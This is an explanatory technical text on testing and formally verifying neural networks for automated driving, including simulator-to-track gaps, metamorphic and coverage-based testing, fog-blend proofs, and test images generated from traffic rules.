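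In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before stopping and how long the pedestrian hesitated. The car's centre had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian, and about 2 per cent of 1,294 simulated tests violated this requirement. The researchers chose seven tests, some unsafe in simulation and some safe, and ran them 23 times on the track with a dummy.

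| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%) | 3 |
| Safe | 15 | 1 | 14 (93.3%) |

One of the five unsafe runs was a collision. The simulator was clearly useful for choosing tests, because a random choice would have produced few failures and track runs were slow. Each took 10 to 15 minutes, after eight people had spent half a day setting up. The percentages are very uncertain, though. Even if the eight runs were independent, five failures would be compatible with a true failure rate from about 25 to 91 per cent.

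Individual runs also differed a lot from their simulations. In the one unexpected failure, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, while the simulated distance was 5.85 metres. Five attempts at another test gave minimum distances between 3.4 and 14.4 metres. Some of this variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand. To allow for that, the researchers put the timings measured on the track into the simulator. The worst mismatch between the real and simulated paths was still equivalent to 5 to 11 metres or seconds, and they concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

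In the replayed logs, planning appeared to be at fault in four of the six unsafe runs, in which the car switched between giving way and going ahead. Prediction appeared to be at fault in one, and perception in the collision, where the car failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. Most of these failures therefore did not depend on how realistic the simulated pedestrian looked. All of TaxiNet's failures came from perception, so they may carry over less reliably from simulation to the real world.

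*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false alarms (simulated failures that do not happen in reality) from false confidence (real failures that the simulator misses). On the track, three of eight unsafe predictions were false alarms in this sense, and one of 15 safe predictions gave false confidence. False confidence is more dangerous. It is also harder to measure, because testers have little reason to repeat safe-looking runs on an expensive track.

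The survey covers 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap. Only 61 report measurements in more than one of four categories: sensor realism, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes. Even those do not establish which differences change whether a test passes or fails. According to the survey, making a simulation more realistic does not by itself show that simulated and physical tests will agree. Similarity scores for generated runway images have the same limitation, since an image can match closely overall and still lack a stripe of shadow that changes the steering.

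TaxiNet's readable outputs would make a more direct comparison fairly easy. Engineers could photograph a runway from an aircraft's wing at surveyed positions, render the same views in the simulator and compare the network's two estimates for each pair. Photographs from clear afternoons, with the aircraft's shadow in the frame, would show whether the failure VerifAI found in simulation also occurs with real images.

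## Steering networks: test images and proofs about the conditions between them

TaxiNet passes two readable numbers to its controller, and researchers located its faults by replacing those numbers with the true values. They can't do this with a steering network, which converts the pixels of a camera frame directly into a steering angle. A tester can see how the car will steer but not whether the network has detected a bend in the road. Most frames also have no single correct angle, so engineers first tested these networks by comparing one output with another. More recently, they have calculated how much the angle can vary over a whole range of images.

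### Comparing one output with another

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, trained three steering networks on the same public driving footage and searched for images on which they disagreed. The search starts from a photo for which all the networks give the same answer, *c*. It picks one network and changes the photo to increase this total:

(scores for *c* in the other networks) − λ₁ × (score for *c* in the chosen network) + λ₂ × (output of a neuron that no test has activated yet)

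The tester sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂. The program calculates how each pixel affects the total, then adjusts the pixel values in small steps to increase it. In the main driving experiment, the program could only brighten or darken the whole photo. Even so, 2,000 starting photos produced between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each network. In one example, a network correctly turned left on the original photo but turned right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

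A disagreement doesn't show which network is wrong, and the method misses any error that all the networks share. Shared errors are a real limitation when the networks have learned from the same footage.

A metamorphic relation needs only one network. *DeepRoad* (2018) gives the general form. For a program *p*, a known change *f* to the input must produce a known change *g* in the output:

*p*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*p*(*x*))

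For example, sin(−*x*) = −sin(*x*), so a tester can check a sine program by comparing its outputs for 2 and −2, without knowing the sine of either. For steering, *f* adds rain or fog to the photo and *g* leaves the steering angle unchanged.

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, applied this idea to three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a public self-driving contest. Requiring identical angles would have raised many false alarms, so they used a looser rule:

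(human driver's angle − network's angle on the altered photo)² ≤ λ × (network's mean squared error on unaltered photos)

The rule uses the human driver's recorded angle, so it works only on labelled footage and is not purely a relation between two outputs. With λ = 5, it allows errors of up to 2.2 times the network's typical error. That is about 12 to 18 degrees based on the published error figures, so the rule catches only large errors.

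With λ = 5, Tian and colleagues reported 6,339 errors: 4,448 in fog, 741 in rain, 820 from combinations of changes and 330 from single changes such as blur. They checked the errors by hand and judged 130 to be false alarms. One network's response to the fog, a single Photoshop effect, accounts for 4,112 errors, nearly two-thirds of the total. The total also falls from about 39,700 with λ = 1 to 3,500 with λ = 10. The count is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the networks are, but the images are useful as tests.

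They also retrained one network with some of the altered photos. Its mean squared error on the remaining foggy photos fell from 0.18 to 0.10. The same effect produced the fog in both sets, so this improvement is little evidence that the network would steer better in real fog.

### Counting activated neurons

Both tools were also designed to maximise neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test. Pei and colleagues proposed it as a replacement for structural code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run. Testing the steering networks on ten random photos ran all of their code but activated less than 4 per cent of their neurons.

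This is a good argument against using code coverage for networks, but it doesn't show that neuron coverage is any better. Two tests, *x* = −1 and *x* = 1, give full neuron coverage of the toy network from the ACAS Xu proofs, *y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), but leave every other input unchecked. Sun, Huang and colleagues noted in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that a few training images can be enough to fully cover a larger network too.

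The original experiments also gave weak support for using coverage. When Pei and colleagues included coverage in the search on networks that read handwritten digits, they found 10 to 14 per cent fewer disagreements. They argued that the images were more diverse, but they measured diversity by how much the pixels had changed, which doesn't show that the failures had different causes. Tian and colleagues used coverage to choose combinations of changes, and raised coverage from 46 to 88 per cent in part of one network. They did not check whether an unguided search would find as many errors in the same number of images.

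Later experiments gave stronger evidence against neuron coverage. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that increasing coverage led to test sets that revealed fewer defects and looked less natural. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared coverage-guided searches with searches that follow the gradient towards a wrong answer. A replication, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), found that the gradient searches uncovered more failures.

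Other researchers proposed stricter measures, both before and after these experiments. In 2018, Sun and colleagues adapted a criterion from aviation software. Their version counts pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers, and two inputs cover a pair if they meet these conditions:

- The first neuron switches between on and off.
- Every other neuron in its layer stays as it was.
- The second neuron switches too.

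On ten small digit networks, the search by Sun and colleagues covered 87 to 100 per cent of the pairs. Between 6 and 19 per cent of the resulting input pairs were adversarial examples, meaning two nearly identical images that get different labels. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that results of this kind probably come from searching for adversarial examples, not from the coverage. That objection applies here because Sun and colleagues' program looked for the closest possible pair of images.

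*NPC* (2022) measures coverage of the paths that drive a network's decision. Its score generally rose as the researchers added misclassified images to a test set, and it rose more consistently than older scores. This is useful, but the researchers had to know which images were misclassified to show it.

Research on these measures continued in 2025 with *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, which again starts from the analogy with program statements. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) reviewed a leading criterion from 2023 and found that it lacks two basic properties of a coverage measure, because adding a test can lower the score and running the same tests in a different order can change it. They also questioned the method used in the original experiments to judge which test sets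 were better. So a high coverage score is still not good evidence that a steering network is safe.

### A single number for the strength of fog

DeepTest checks one fog setting at a time. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, tried to use a proof to cover every fog strength between clear air and full fog. They used the CARLA driving simulator, where a network steered a car using a front camera. The car drove at a constant 20 mph (8.94 metres per second) on a highway loop and on an urban arterial road with tighter corners.

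They trained two networks for each road, one on clear conditions alone and one on clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. They call these clear-trained and mixed-trained.

For each of a series of positions along the road, they rendered a clear image and a degraded one from exactly the same viewpoint. They then blended the two:

*x*(*s*) = *x*(clear) + *s* × [*x*(degraded) − *x*(clear)], for *s* between 0 and 1

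If a pixel has brightness 0.8 in the clear image and 0.6 in fog, it has brightness 0.7 at *s* = 0.5. Thousands of pixels depend on one unknown number, *s*, which makes the verifier's task much easier and excludes the meaningless images that would make a pixel-by-pixel proof fail.

The verifier uses CROWN, the basic version of α,β-CROWN. As in the ACAS Xu toy example, it limits each ReLU with straight lines. If a neuron's input *z* can be anywhere from −*l* to *u*, with both *l* and *u* positive, then ReLU(*z*) lies on or below the straight line

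*u*(*z* + *l*)/(*u* + *l*)

and on or above a second line, such as 0. CROWN combines these lines through all the layers until the steering angle lies between two straight-line functions of *s*.

These limits can be loose. Suppose *z* = *s* − 0.3, so *z* runs from −0.3 to 0.7. At *z* = 0 the upper line gives 0.21, although the true output is 0. The researchers therefore divided the range of *s* into 16 sub-intervals and bounded each separately. In this example, 15 of them keep *z* on one side of zero, where the ReLU is exactly linear. In the other, *z* runs from −0.05 to 0.0125, and the error at *z* = 0 shrinks to 0.01. Using too few sub-intervals could change a verdict. With four, the bound in one case was 1.07 times the permitted limit.

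### From a lane width to a steering tolerance

A limit on steering means little until someone has worked out how much steering error the car can afford. The lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the car is 2.164 metres wide, so a centred car can move sideways by

(3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 metres, or 2.19 feet

before it leaves its lane. Suppose the steering is wrong by a small constant angle Δ. A car with speed *v* and wheelbase *L* turns away from its course at a rate of *v*Δ/*L*. After *t* seconds its heading is wrong by *v*Δ*t*/*L*, and it drifts sideways at *v* times that. Adding up the drift over *T* seconds gives

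sideways error = *v*²*T*²Δ/(2*L*)

Setting this equal to 0.668 metres, with *L* = 3.005 metres and *T* = 1.85 seconds, gives Δ = 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees. The networks output steering as a fraction of 70 degrees, so the tolerance is 0.84/70 = 0.0120.

*T* is how long a steering error lasts before the car corrects it. Ghalan and colleagues chose its value by looking at when cars began to leave the lane on the highway, then used the same value on the arterial. The highway results are therefore partly a test on the data used to choose *T*, but the highway verdicts stay the same when *T* varies by a factor of 1.7.

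The researchers applied the tolerance to the average steering change over a lap, because one bad frame does not take a car off the road. At each position, they calculated how far the degraded image moves the network's steering from its steering on the clear image. They call a case certified if the average stays within 0.0120 even when every position has its own worst value of *s*.

The arterial had 133 positions. Ten strengths at each would make 10¹³³ combinations, which Ghalan and colleagues call impossible to drive or to sample. Nobody could drive them all, but a tester could find the worst average among them by running the network on 1,330 stored images. This works because the positions are independent, so the worst average is the average of the worst values at each position. The proof's real advantage is that it also covers the strengths between the ten samples.

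### Driven laps and proofs compared

The researchers ran each network for three laps in each condition at full strength. The distances below are the furthest the car strayed from the lane centre.

| Network (ReLU neurons) | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear-trained (5,152) | 0.91 ft | 1.32 ft; certified | Left lane; not certified | Left lane; not certified |
| Highway, mixed-trained (15,456) | 0.39 ft | 0.37 ft; certified | 0.85 ft; certified | 0.54 ft; certified |
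| Arterial, clear-trained (50,944) | 1.37 ft | Left lane; not certified | Left lane; not certified | Left lane; not certified |
| Arterial, mixed-trained (101,888) | 1.30 ft | 1.95 ft; not certified | 1.00 ft; not certified | 2.19 ft; certified |

The clear column has no verdicts because clear images are the reference, so their deviation is zero by definition. The proofs and the laps agree in ten of the other 12 cases.

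A much simpler rule, that each network copes with the conditions in its training and no others, would have been right in 11 of the 12 cases, slightly better than the proofs. The mixed-trained networks were also bound to pass, since the researchers kept training them until they could drive in all four conditions. The proofs beat the simple rule in only one case, by correctly certifying the clear-trained highway network in fog.

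For the mixed-trained arterial network, the proofs and laps give different results in fog and at night. For both conditions, the researchers found a set of strengths, one for each position, that pushes the average to about 1.2 times the tolerance, so the proof could not succeed for either. But a lap uses the same strength throughout, and they found no single strength that breaks the limit. A lap would reproduce the violation in fog only if the fog thickened and thinned along the road in a pattern that pushed the steering the same way at each position.

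Other results give reason to doubt this network in fog. The researchers trained 16 more mixed-trained networks for the arterial, using two widths and eight random starts, and drove 83 laps under a stricter limit. None of the networks passed, and every one that reached the fog test failed it. The failure to certify the network at night looks more like excess caution, because the car strayed only 1.00 foot. Low sun, the only arterial condition the proof certified, was the one in which the car used up its whole 2.19 feet, so a certificate here is evidently a poor guide to how much room the car has left.

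### Failures that the worst strength does not explain

Ghalan and colleagues base their main conclusion on the clear-trained arterial network. The biases below are lap averages divided by the tolerance, so a value above 1 means the average bias exceeds the tolerance.

| Condition | Bias at full strength | Worst single strength | Bias at that strength | Driven laps, at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
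| Fog | 0.69 | 0.41 | 1.01 | All left the lane |
| Low sun | 0.37 | 0.60 | 1.87 | All left the lane |

A check only at full strength would have passed both cases. The researchers say the failure was "between the test cases the whole time" and that checking every strength revealed it.

The evidence doesn't support this reading. The cars left the lane on roads where the strength was 1 throughout, so a large bias at strength 0.41 cannot have pushed them off. At the only strength the researchers tested by driving, the calculated bias was within tolerance, but the car still failed. The refusals were therefore correct, but probably not for the reason given, because the intermediate strength doesn't faithfully explain these failures.

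One possible cause is that the tolerance allows the error from fog to take up the car's whole margin in the lane, although this network already strayed 1.37 feet in clear conditions. A bias of 0.69 corresponds to another 1.5 feet, and if both errors were in the same direction, the car would be well outside its lane. For low sun, the two errors would total 2.18 feet, almost exactly the limit.

Averaging over the lap could also hide the failure. If the steering is wrong by ten times the tolerance at one of the 133 positions and perfect at the rest, the average error is only 0.075 times the tolerance, but an error that large would take the car out of its lane in well under 1.85 seconds. Left and right errors at different places also cancel. The arterial is about three-quarters straight, with some corners as tight as 22 metres in radius, so large errors in a few corners would barely affect the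 average. The researchers tried judging each network by its worst frame, but this rejected networks that drove well. An average over a few seconds of driving might be a better compromise.

They could test both ideas with the images they already have, by looking at the steering deviations just before each car left the lane.

The network might drive even worse at the intermediate strengths, so they are still worth investigating. The researchers have not yet driven laps at those strengths but plan to. The low-sun prediction is more reliable than the fog prediction, because the fog figure exceeds the limit by only 1 per cent and the limit depends on *T*. With *T* = 1.5 seconds, which would leave every highway verdict unchanged, the fog bias falls to 0.66 while the low-sun bias is still 1.23.

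### Blended fog and real fog

Even a valid proof about blends of a clear and a foggy image may not apply to thinner fog, because real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, whereas a blend mixes in the same share of the foggy image at every pixel. If full fog lets through 50 per cent of the light from a lane marking 20 metres away, it lets through about 6 per cent from a marking at 80 metres. The table compares fog of half the density with a half-strength blend.

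| Distance to marking | Full fog | Fog of half the density | Blend at *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 metres | 50% | 71% | 75% |
| 80 metres | 6% | 25% | 53% |

The near marking looks much the same in the blend and in the thinner fog, but the far one is twice as clear in the blend. A network that uses distant markings to prepare for a bend could therefore steer correctly on the blend and wrongly in the thinner fog.

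The other conditions have similar problems. The simulator switches on the car's headlights when the sun is below the horizon, so a blend between day and night shows half-bright headlights under a half-dark sky. A blend towards low sun shows a faint shadow over the whole road, while a real shadow would move across the road as the sun went down.

Ghalan and colleagues had good reason to be wary of this. They first tried a standard fog formula, but abandoned it because the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's, even though the images matched fairly well. Blends are an improvement because they match the simulator exactly at *s* = 0 and *s* = 1, but the researchers don't report comparing the network's reactions to blended and simulated fog between those values. They could do so by rendering several fog densities at each position and checking whether the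 steering stays within the range calculated from the blends.

The researchers checked only one position in every eight control steps, or about every 14 metres, so the proof also does not cover the frames in between. All the images come from a simulator, so the reality gap that affects TaxiNet applies here as well.

The networks are small by the standards of modern driving software, and the two highway networks use images of just 84 × 28 pixels. Size may be less of an obstacle than it looks, because the range of one unknown number is easy to divide into pieces however large the network is. Rain was harder because the simulator draws it differently at each moment, so no fixed pair of images can represent it.

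### Input sets from a learned code

A blend describes one kind of change at one place. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to cover many road scenes at once. They used a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress an image and rebuild it. The encoder turns a grey image of 80 × 64 pixels into eight numbers, its latent code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. The proof then works as follows:

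1. Encode images from a simulated drive and label each code with a steering value.
2. Take the codes for one range of steering, for example 0.1 to 0.4 (a moderate right turn), and leave out the outliers.
3. Draw the smallest convex region that contains them.
4. Attach the decoder to the steering network, which gives a single network with eight inputs.
5. Use a verifier to prove that every code in the region leads to steering between 0.1 and 0.4.

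This resembles the generated camera images in the TaxiNet proofs, but the region now corresponds to a driving situation that people can name.

The researchers checked two steering networks against five requirements, two about turning in the correct direction and three about staying within a range. Both networks met all five on ordinary images, and each proof took less than a second. The researchers then trained new autoencoders on images that included changes in brightness or motion blur. With these, 45 of the 50 checks succeeded. Four of the five failures concerned moderate right turns, so engineers know where to look for more test images.

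Proofs over ranges of individual pixels took roughly 7 to 11 times as long, but the times are not strictly comparable because the two methods cover different sets of images.

As with the generators for TaxiNet, the guarantee applies only to images that the decoder can produce. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that the network steers almost the same on a rebuilt image as on the original. They train for a difference of about 1 per cent but do not prove that it holds. A decoder that blurs away a faint lane marking would remove a detail that matters for steering.

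The paper also describes the labels inconsistently, in one place as the steering that the simulator's autopilot recorded and in another as the output of the network under test. If the program uses the network's output, a network that steers wrongly on a whole group of similar images could still pass, because its own mistakes would define the group. The method assumes that every code between the codes of two right-turn images represents a right turn. That is plausible for similar bends, but a code between two very different bends might decode to a straight road.

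The regions are easier to interpret than the codes. A region can have a readable label such as "moderate right turns", but none of the eight numbers in a code has a stated meaning such as fog density or time of day, so the proof does not translate directly into an operational design domain. But when a proof fails on a particular code, engineers can decode it into a picture and judge whether the network steered wrongly or the picture never showed a right turn.

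## The Virginia driving code turned into test images

Testers can sometimes check a steering network's output directly against a traffic rule, without comparing it with another output. For example, if a car is a few metres ahead, the network should not speed up, whatever the ideal braking force is. RBT4DNN, a method introduced in 2025, turns such written rules into test images.

They tried it on a network that converts one camera frame into a steering angle and an acceleration, and took seven driving rules from the Virginia driving code. One of them concerns following too closely:

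If a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front, and in the same lane, then the network shall not accelerate.

The "if" half is the precondition and the "then" half is the postcondition. For a network *N*, the rule requires that for every image *x*,

precondition(*x*) ⇒ postcondition(*N*(*x*))

A test vector for this rule is an image that satisfies the precondition, together with the requirement that the acceleration is not above zero. This requirement, the second half of the rule, is the oracle. Checking it takes one comparison, but getting the images is hard.

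### Where the ten metres come from

The Code of Virginia's *Following too closely* section forbids driving closer than is "reasonable and prudent", given the speed of both vehicles, the traffic and the state of the road. It does not mention the 10 metres. A single frame shows neither vehicle's speed, so nobody could apply that standard to it. The researchers instead tested what they call necessary conditions for safe driving, which are simple enough to check on one image.

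The Virginia DMV's *Virginia Driver's Manual* gives a rough idea of how much weaker the rule is. It recommends a gap of two, three or four seconds, depending on speed.

| Speed | Recommended gap | Distance at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 2 seconds | 9 metres |
| 25 mph | 2 seconds | 22 metres |
| 45 mph | 3 seconds | 60 metres |
| 55 mph | 4 seconds | 98 metres |

A network that speeds up 15 metres behind a truck at 55 mph does not break the test rule, because the precondition does not apply. A network that holds a steady 55 mph only 5 metres behind does not break it either. A pass therefore means only that the network avoided one plainly bad action on the test images. A failure should be more serious, because the rule is so easy to satisfy.

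But the rule is stricter than the law in some situations. When a queue moves off at a green light, the drivers behind the first legally accelerate with another car less than 10 metres ahead. Some test failures may be harmless in this way, because a single frame does not show whether the car in front is pulling away. Similarly, one steering rule forbids a car in the rightmost lane from steering right outside a junction, but the car has to steer right when the road bends that way.

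### A glossary in place of pixels

Nobody can write "within 10 metres, in front, and in the same lane" as a formula over the 691,200 pixel values in each driving image. The formula would have to be true for a black van in shadow and a white hatchback in sunlight, and false for a van in the next lane.

RBT4DNN uses a glossary instead. Each term is a semantic feature that an image either has or lacks, such as "in the same lane". A precondition combines terms with "and", "or" and "not". Distances are divided into bands, so "within 10 metres" means "within 4 metres, or between 4 and 7, or between 7 and 10".

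Somebody or something then has to decide which terms are true of each image. For the driving images, which came from the CARLA simulator, the researchers reused a program that produces scene graphs. A scene graph is a list of the things in a scene and the spatial relations between them. The car that carries the camera is called the ego vehicle, and a small graph might contain these relations:

- the ego vehicle is in lane 1
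- lane 2 is to the left of lane 1
- car 17 is in lane 2

The program follows the chain from the ego vehicle to car 17 and outputs the term "in the lane to the left". If car 17 were in lane 1, ahead of the ego vehicle and 7 to 10 metres away, the image would satisfy the precondition of the following rule.

This method labelled all 10,885 images in the collection without a human drawing boxes. For photographs without scene graphs, the researchers used a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, to check whether each term applied. Any labelling mistake carries over to the tests. The researchers looked at ten celebrity portraits that their classifiers had rejected despite labels of "eyeglasses" and "wavy hair". Four of the people did not have wavy hair and one had no glasses.

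### Tuning an image generator on the rule

The labelled images that satisfy the precondition could serve as tests, but there may be only a few hundred, and the network may have trained on them. The researchers used them to tune an image generator, which can produce as many new images as a tester wants. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) describes a wider shift to generated tests for neural networks, and explains that these tests don't depend on a suitable starting image.

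The generator, FLUX.1-dev, is a diffusion model with 12 billion weights. It starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a picture that fits a written description. Retraining all of it would need far more images than a rare precondition supplies, so the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This leaves each original table of weights *W* alone and adds a correction made from two thin tables:

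*W* + *B* × *A*

If *W* is 1,000 by 1,000, it holds a million weights. If *B* is 1,000 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 1,000, training sets only 16,000. Tuning took about 80 minutes per driving rule on one graphics processor. Each rule needed its own correction, because a single correction shared by all the rules produced images that matched the rules' preconditions less often.

### What the tests found

The evaluation covered 23 rules over four image collections, with six rules for handwritten digits, six for portraits, seven for driving and four for animal photographs. The researchers measured the first three collections in the most detail.

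To check consistency, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each glossary term and used them to count how many generated images satisfied their rule's preconditions. The average was 91.9 per cent over 19 rules, but 82.3 per cent for driving, where individual rules ranged from 65 to 97 per cent. Classifier error explains part of the shortfall, since the classifiers recognised only about 95 per cent of held-out driving images that satisfied the preconditions.

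Tuning improved both realism and diversity. Realism was measured by a distance score, where 0 means that two sets of images have the same statistics. For the following rule, this score fell from 0.149 to 0.036 after tuning. The diversity score compares how often each glossary term appears in the generated images and in the training images that fit the rule, with 0 again a perfect match. It fell from 0.071 to 0.043. This is a modest standard of diversity, because a generator that meets it reproduces the mix it was tuned on, including any gaps.

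The researchers then ran the driving network on 1,000 images per rule and repeated this ten times.

| If the image shows | The network shall | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle within 10 metres, in front, in the same lane | Not accelerate | Over 10% |
| A red or yellow light for the car's lane | Decelerate | Over 10%, and the researchers call the rate very high |
| A green light, and no vehicle within 10 metres in front in the same lane | Accelerate | About 11% |
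| The car in the rightmost or leftmost lane, outside a junction (two rules) | Not steer off that side | 0.3% or none |
| A vehicle within 7 metres in the lane to the left or right (two rules) | Not steer towards it | 0.3% or none |

Most failures under the red-light rule were real violations of the rule as written, but the light was often too far away for a driver to need to brake yet. The researchers suggest adding "within 25 metres" to the rule. As with the second ACAS Xu property, the test had found a fault in the specification.

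For the rule on following other vehicles, the inspected failures mostly did show a close vehicle ahead. The acceleration limit is exactly zero, so the pass rate doesn't distinguish gentle acceleration from hard. Some of these failures may be small, since the network's typical acceleration error on ordinary data was about 0.6 in its own units (the square root of a mean squared error of 0.331).

Across the digits, portraits and driving images, 17 of the 19 rules produced failures. On animal photographs, three strong classifiers passed between 93.7 and 99.5 per cent of tests. The rule was again deliberately weak, requiring only that a picture of an insect get the name of some insect. All three classifiers failed on several pictures of an insect on a large flower, which they labelled as the flower.

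### When an image breaks its own precondition

Suppose the generator draws the car ahead at 15 metres instead of 9. If the network accelerates, the test reports a false fault, and if it brakes, the test records a pass that doesn't show whether the network follows the rule.

All the failures examined under the green-light rule came from the image generator. The researchers checked 30 failed tests, and every image had a vehicle within 10 metres in front, which violated the rule's precondition. The network was therefore right not to proceed. The tuning images had included vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead, and the researchers suspect that the generator never learned the exact distance. After they removed those images and tuned the generator again, one of 1,000 new tests failed, and that image did not satisfy the precondition either.

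The published false-alarm rate makes this look milder than it was. The researchers calculate

false alarms = (share of failed tests with a broken precondition) × (share of tests that failed)

which comes to 11.3 per cent for the green-light rule, because it is a share of all tests. A developer who has to look into the failures cares about the first factor alone, and that was 100 per cent in the sample.

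False alarms can outnumber real faults even when the generator is good. Suppose 950 of 1,000 images satisfy the precondition, and the network fails on 1 per cent of those but on half of the other 50. The tester gets nine or ten real faults and 25 false alarms. This ratio gets worse as the network improves, so someone has to check the failures before anyone acts on them.

The researchers inspected 30 failures for each of the ten cases with a pass rate below 90 per cent. They judged all 300 images realistic and disagreed about the precondition in only 1.7 per cent of them. But they were judging their own method, and they admit that a person can hardly tell 9.5 metres from 10.5. Even if all 30 images for a rule are fine, up to one in ten of the rule's failure images could still be wrong under the 3/*n* bound.

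### Changing what the rule does not mention

The rule on following another car doesn't mention that car's colour, so colour should make no difference to whether the network obeys it. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to test the same driving network. It started from 100 images on which the network obeyed the rule and used an image-editing model to change one feature at a time, with ten edits per image. In this metamorphic test, a network that obeys the traffic rule on the original image should also obey it on the edited copy.

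| Change to the vehicle ahead | Edited images on which the network accelerated |
|---|---|
| Green | 39.7% |
| Blue | 11.3% |
| Truck | 10.5% |
| Green truck | 25.5% |

Replacing the background caused no failures under this rule. The difference between the green and blue results is good evidence that colour itself matters, since the same model made both edits and they would share most of its side effects.

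For the rule about not steering left from the leftmost lane, at least 99.7 per cent of RBT4DNN's tests had passed, but only 9.7 per cent passed after Mozumder and colleagues replaced the whole background. The first set of images may have been too close to the training mix to expose the weakness. Some edits may also have changed the course of the road, making it correct to steer left. The classifiers found that the preconditions still held in about 90 per cent of the images, but this rule's precondition does not cover bends, so the check could not rule out such changes.

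An expert chooses some of the features and writes them down as a tree, for example vehicle, then colour, then green. The expert leaves out any feature that the rule depends on, because changing a school bus into a sedan would make a rule about stopped school buses meaningless. The tree can also have open branches. To fill these, a vision-language model compares each failed image with its original and describes what changed, and the program groups similar descriptions. This is how the program found teal, which nobody had put in the tree.

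### Rules that unfold over a drive

A single image cannot show one car catching up with another, so *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) generates simulated drives. It works from rules written in a language that combines scene graphs with temporal logic, the kind of notation that Boeing's TaxiNet requirement used. An earlier study found that this language can express 110 of the 114 applicable rules in the traffic chapter of the Virginia code.

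In the paper's version of the rule against following too closely, the precondition describes a change. The ego vehicle must go from not meeting all three of these conditions to meeting them all at the next moment: it is too close to a moving vehicle, in the same lane, and behind it. Three conditions can be not all true in 2³ − 1 = 7 ways, and four of these are physically possible starting points. A test suite that always starts with both vehicles in the same lane and closes the gap would miss the case where the ego vehicle comes to meet all three conditions by changing lanes.

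STADA turns each way of meeting the precondition into tests in four steps:

1. It draws a graph of the vehicles and the relations that must hold at the start and later.
2. It writes a Scenic program that places the vehicles accordingly.
3. It picks routes that could bring about the later relations, choosing ones that differ a lot from each other.
4. It runs the drive in CARLA and adjusts the other vehicles' speeds so that they stay near the ego vehicle.

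Afterwards, a program checks the recorded scene graphs to see whether the precondition was ever met. This is an advantage over generated pictures because the simulator has every vehicle's position, so a drive that never met the precondition can't be mistaken for a valid test.

Saha and colleagues ran 80 simulations with each of two driving agents. STADA reached 12 of 15 possible configurations with both agents. Placing vehicles at random reached two or three, and random placement with ten times as many vehicles reached five. STADA passed five within about a dozen simulations. A language model that wrote Scenic programs from descriptions reached one or two, but only three of its eight programs compiled.

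One configuration that STADA missed required two cars to enter a junction in the same twentieth of a second. When the researchers allowed a short delay, STADA achieved it within 0.15 seconds for one agent and 0.4 seconds for the other. Another required the car to overtake through the opposing lane. Neither agent did this on any route it was given, and a tester who arranges the road and traffic still cannot control how the system under test behaves.

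These results measure how many situations the tests reached, not how often the agents then broke the rules. All the drives also took place on one map, at noon in clear weather.

### Choosing which combinations to test

The following rule fixes three things about a scene and does not specify anything else. Ten further yes/no features give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and each extra feature doubles the number. NIST, the US standards institute, recommends covering arrays for autonomous systems so that the tests include rare combinations.

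A set of tests has *t*-way coverage if, for every choice of *t* features, each possible combination of their values appears in at least one test. A covering array is a table of tests with this property. Pairwise coverage is the case *t* = 2. Ten features form 45 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, so there are 180 to cover. Six tests are enough:

| Feature | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Test 6 |
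|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rain | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Fog | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Truck ahead | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vehicle ahead is blue | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vehicle in the left lane | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vehicle in the right lane | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trees by the road | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
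| Traffic-light pole in view | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Road bends | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Test 1 covers the no/no combination for every pair of features. In the other five tests, each feature has exactly three yeses. Two sets of three yeses cannot fit into five tests without overlapping, so every pair has yes/yes in at least one test. Since no two rows are the same, each feature in a pair also has a yes in some test where the other has a no.

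Adding any column's ten values to the rule's three conditions turns that column into a precondition for an image generator, and the oracle stays the same.

Cutting the tests from 1,024 to six assumes that one or two features are enough to trigger any fault, whatever the rest of the scene looks like. The six tests can miss a fault that needs three features. For example, none of the tests in the table has a truck at night with a traffic-light pole in view. Six tests can cover at most 720 of the 960 three-way combinations, but a different table with 12 tests would cover them all.

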